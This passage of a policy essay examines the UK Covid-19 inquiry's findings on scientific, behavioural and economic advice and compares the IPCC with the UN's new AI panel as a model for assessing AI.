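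Some technical experts were also making political judgements. John Edmunds, another modeller, said that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 partly because he wasn't sure they were politically acceptable. What voters and ministers will accept is a question for political scientists, if for any experts at all. But ministers had not told the modellers clearly what they wanted or what they would rule out, so the modellers had to guess. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the inquiry also criticised Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, who hadn't wanted Britain to be the first country to stop trying to contain the virus.

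### Behavioural and economic advice under dispute

The best-known argument about behavioural advice concerns "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. Critics blame it for delaying the first lockdown. *Core government decision making and political governance*, a commentary written during the inquiry's hearings, reports that SPI-B denies ever advising the government that fatigue was a risk, and that SAGE's minutes recorded that fatigue was no reason to delay. Hallett cites the episode as an example of unclear responsibility. The Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office had their own behavioural teams, so a doubtful claim about human nature could influence the debate without anyone having to defend the evidence for it.

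Economic advice had a different weakness. Britain had no equivalent of SAGE for economics, and ministers relied mainly on the Treasury. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said it had no ready-made tools for a pandemic and could not meaningfully estimate the overall cost of a lockdown. In September 2020, officials briefed the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, against a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, calling its economic effects "catastrophic". They did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one, when rising infections might also keep customers at home, so the briefing did not show how much of the damage the lockdown itself would cause.

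Lombardelli had good reasons for caution, since nobody knew how the virus or the public would behave. She called human behaviour a "key driver" of the economic results, yet the Treasury never consulted SPI-B. According to the Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19?*, the Treasury also chose not to use models that combine the epidemic with the economy, and its work was much less open than SAGE's. Outside economists therefore had little chance to correct it.

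The Treasury also made policy without consulting the scientists. In August 2020, under Eat Out to Help Out, the government paid half the price of restaurant meals from Monday to Wednesday. The BBC reports that restaurant bookings on those days were more than 50% higher than in the previous August, and critics say the scheme helped spread the virus. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, both said they first heard of it on the day it was announced. Economists can judge whether a discount will fill restaurants, but they need epidemiologists to judge how that will affect the spread of a virus.

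People still disagree about the results. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) reports Hallett's conclusion that mistakes and delay led to about 23,000 avoidable deaths in the first wave. A commentator for UnHerd (2025) accused her of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths. The estimate has to come from a model because nobody can observe a Britain that locked down earlier, so people who distrust the models will also distrust the estimate.

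### Seats, timing and influence

Some advisory groups would have benefited from a broader membership. The Scottish government's group, for example, had behavioural scientists but no specialists in health economics or ethics. SAGE's organisers often recruited people they already knew, and Leon Danon, a modeller from Bristol, complained that researchers from two London institutions dominated the modelling group. Adding modellers from other universities might have improved the group's advice as much as adding sociologists.

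But SPI-B's experience suggests that membership isn't enough. Its members received vague questions and seldom learned what happened to their answers. Rubin said that advice from SAGE or SPI-B "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". A 2010 review of the swine flu pandemic had found that the government was making too little use of its behavioural advisers, and it had the same problem ten years later. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again working too separately.

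Hallett recommends keeping a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applicants, and publishing scientific, economic and social advice promptly. She also suggests that the subgroups share members and papers. The UK government broadly agrees with her recommendations. A register can widen the choice of advisers, but shared members are more likely to bring a psychologist's warning to modellers while they can still change the model. Whitty warned against making the groups "impossibly large", since a large meeting leaves less time to challenge anyone's reasoning.

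Even well-connected advisers can't make ministers follow their advice. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022), a journal article, argues that Britain had strong expertise, and that ministers' neglect of scientific evidence at critical times was an important cause of its failures. Yet ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences in the first month. Hallett thinks this obscured their responsibility, because they also had to weigh economic, social and political considerations. Scientists then received some of the blame, and abuse, for decisions they had not made.

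Modellers had a similar problem with their scenarios. These were conditional forecasts, but politicians and journalists often treated them as predictions. When the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown, critics attacked the modellers because the worst case didn't happen. A warning about AI that begins "if capabilities keep growing at this rate" could easily be mistaken for a prediction and attacked in the same way.

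### The climate panel as a model for AI

People who want an international body to assess AI often point to the IPCC. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, considers what such a body could copy from it. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve each summary line by line, which gives governments a stake in the findings. The full process takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions to reach a compromise.

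Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two bodies. The United Nations would run a broad assessment on a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Only the UN assessment would follow the climate panel's model.

The UN chose a different design for its panel on AI, which reports every year and works independently of governments. Oweke (2026), in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that it has no plenary, the assembly of member states that sets the climate panel's rules. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have a greater role in nominating and guiding the experts. Richer countries opposed this. The resulting panel is closer to the independent report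 that Pouget and colleagues wanted an organization other than the UN to run. They had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might lose the political support that makes the UN useful.

The comparison with climate is weakest on the science. Climate scientists have studied warming since the nineteenth century and have long records of temperature and emissions. Overland and Sovacool cite a figure that 97% of them agree on the basics. A panel can spend six years on a report because the physics will be much the same at the end. By contrast, the UN panel on AI cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the trend continued, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years even at the slower rate. In one year it would grow between three and eight times, so even an annual report could be out of date when it appeared.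 Companies also hold much of the evidence on AI, and researchers publish many important results without peer review.

A faster schedule is especially difficult for social science. The Danish study of chatbots at work, for example, relied on records that were more than a year old when it appeared. A panel that wants the latest evidence will find more of it in tests of models than in studies of workplaces. But some social research ages more slowly, because the way hospitals pay for scans or courts hear appeals may change little over several generations of AI models.

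Climate and AI are more alike in that much depends on whether governments cooperate, companies change their plans and the public accepts the burden. Those questions remain open even when the science of the hazard is settled. Pouget and colleagues describe radiation science as relatively stable, which helps the UN's radiation committee work with little government involvement. Yet in 1986 British officials still gave hill farmers advice they couldn't follow.

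AI's pace is closer to that of Covid-19 than to that of climate change. SAGE met about once a week on average and revised its advice as evidence arrived, which a body on a six-year cycle can't do. To work this quickly, it issued short consensus minutes that left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, thought this gave ministers too few options. Hallett valued consensus but wanted future minutes to state how confident the group is and why it is uncertain. Such minutes would suit an AI panel whose economists disagree about jobs, because the panel could report the disagreement before it is resolved.

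The UN panel can still adopt such practices, since governments left it to write its own rules. According to Oweke, its leaders must also decide how to handle conflicts of interest, and four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The rules could give the few members who study people the right to review the sections on what AI can do before the panel draws conclusions about AI's effects on society.
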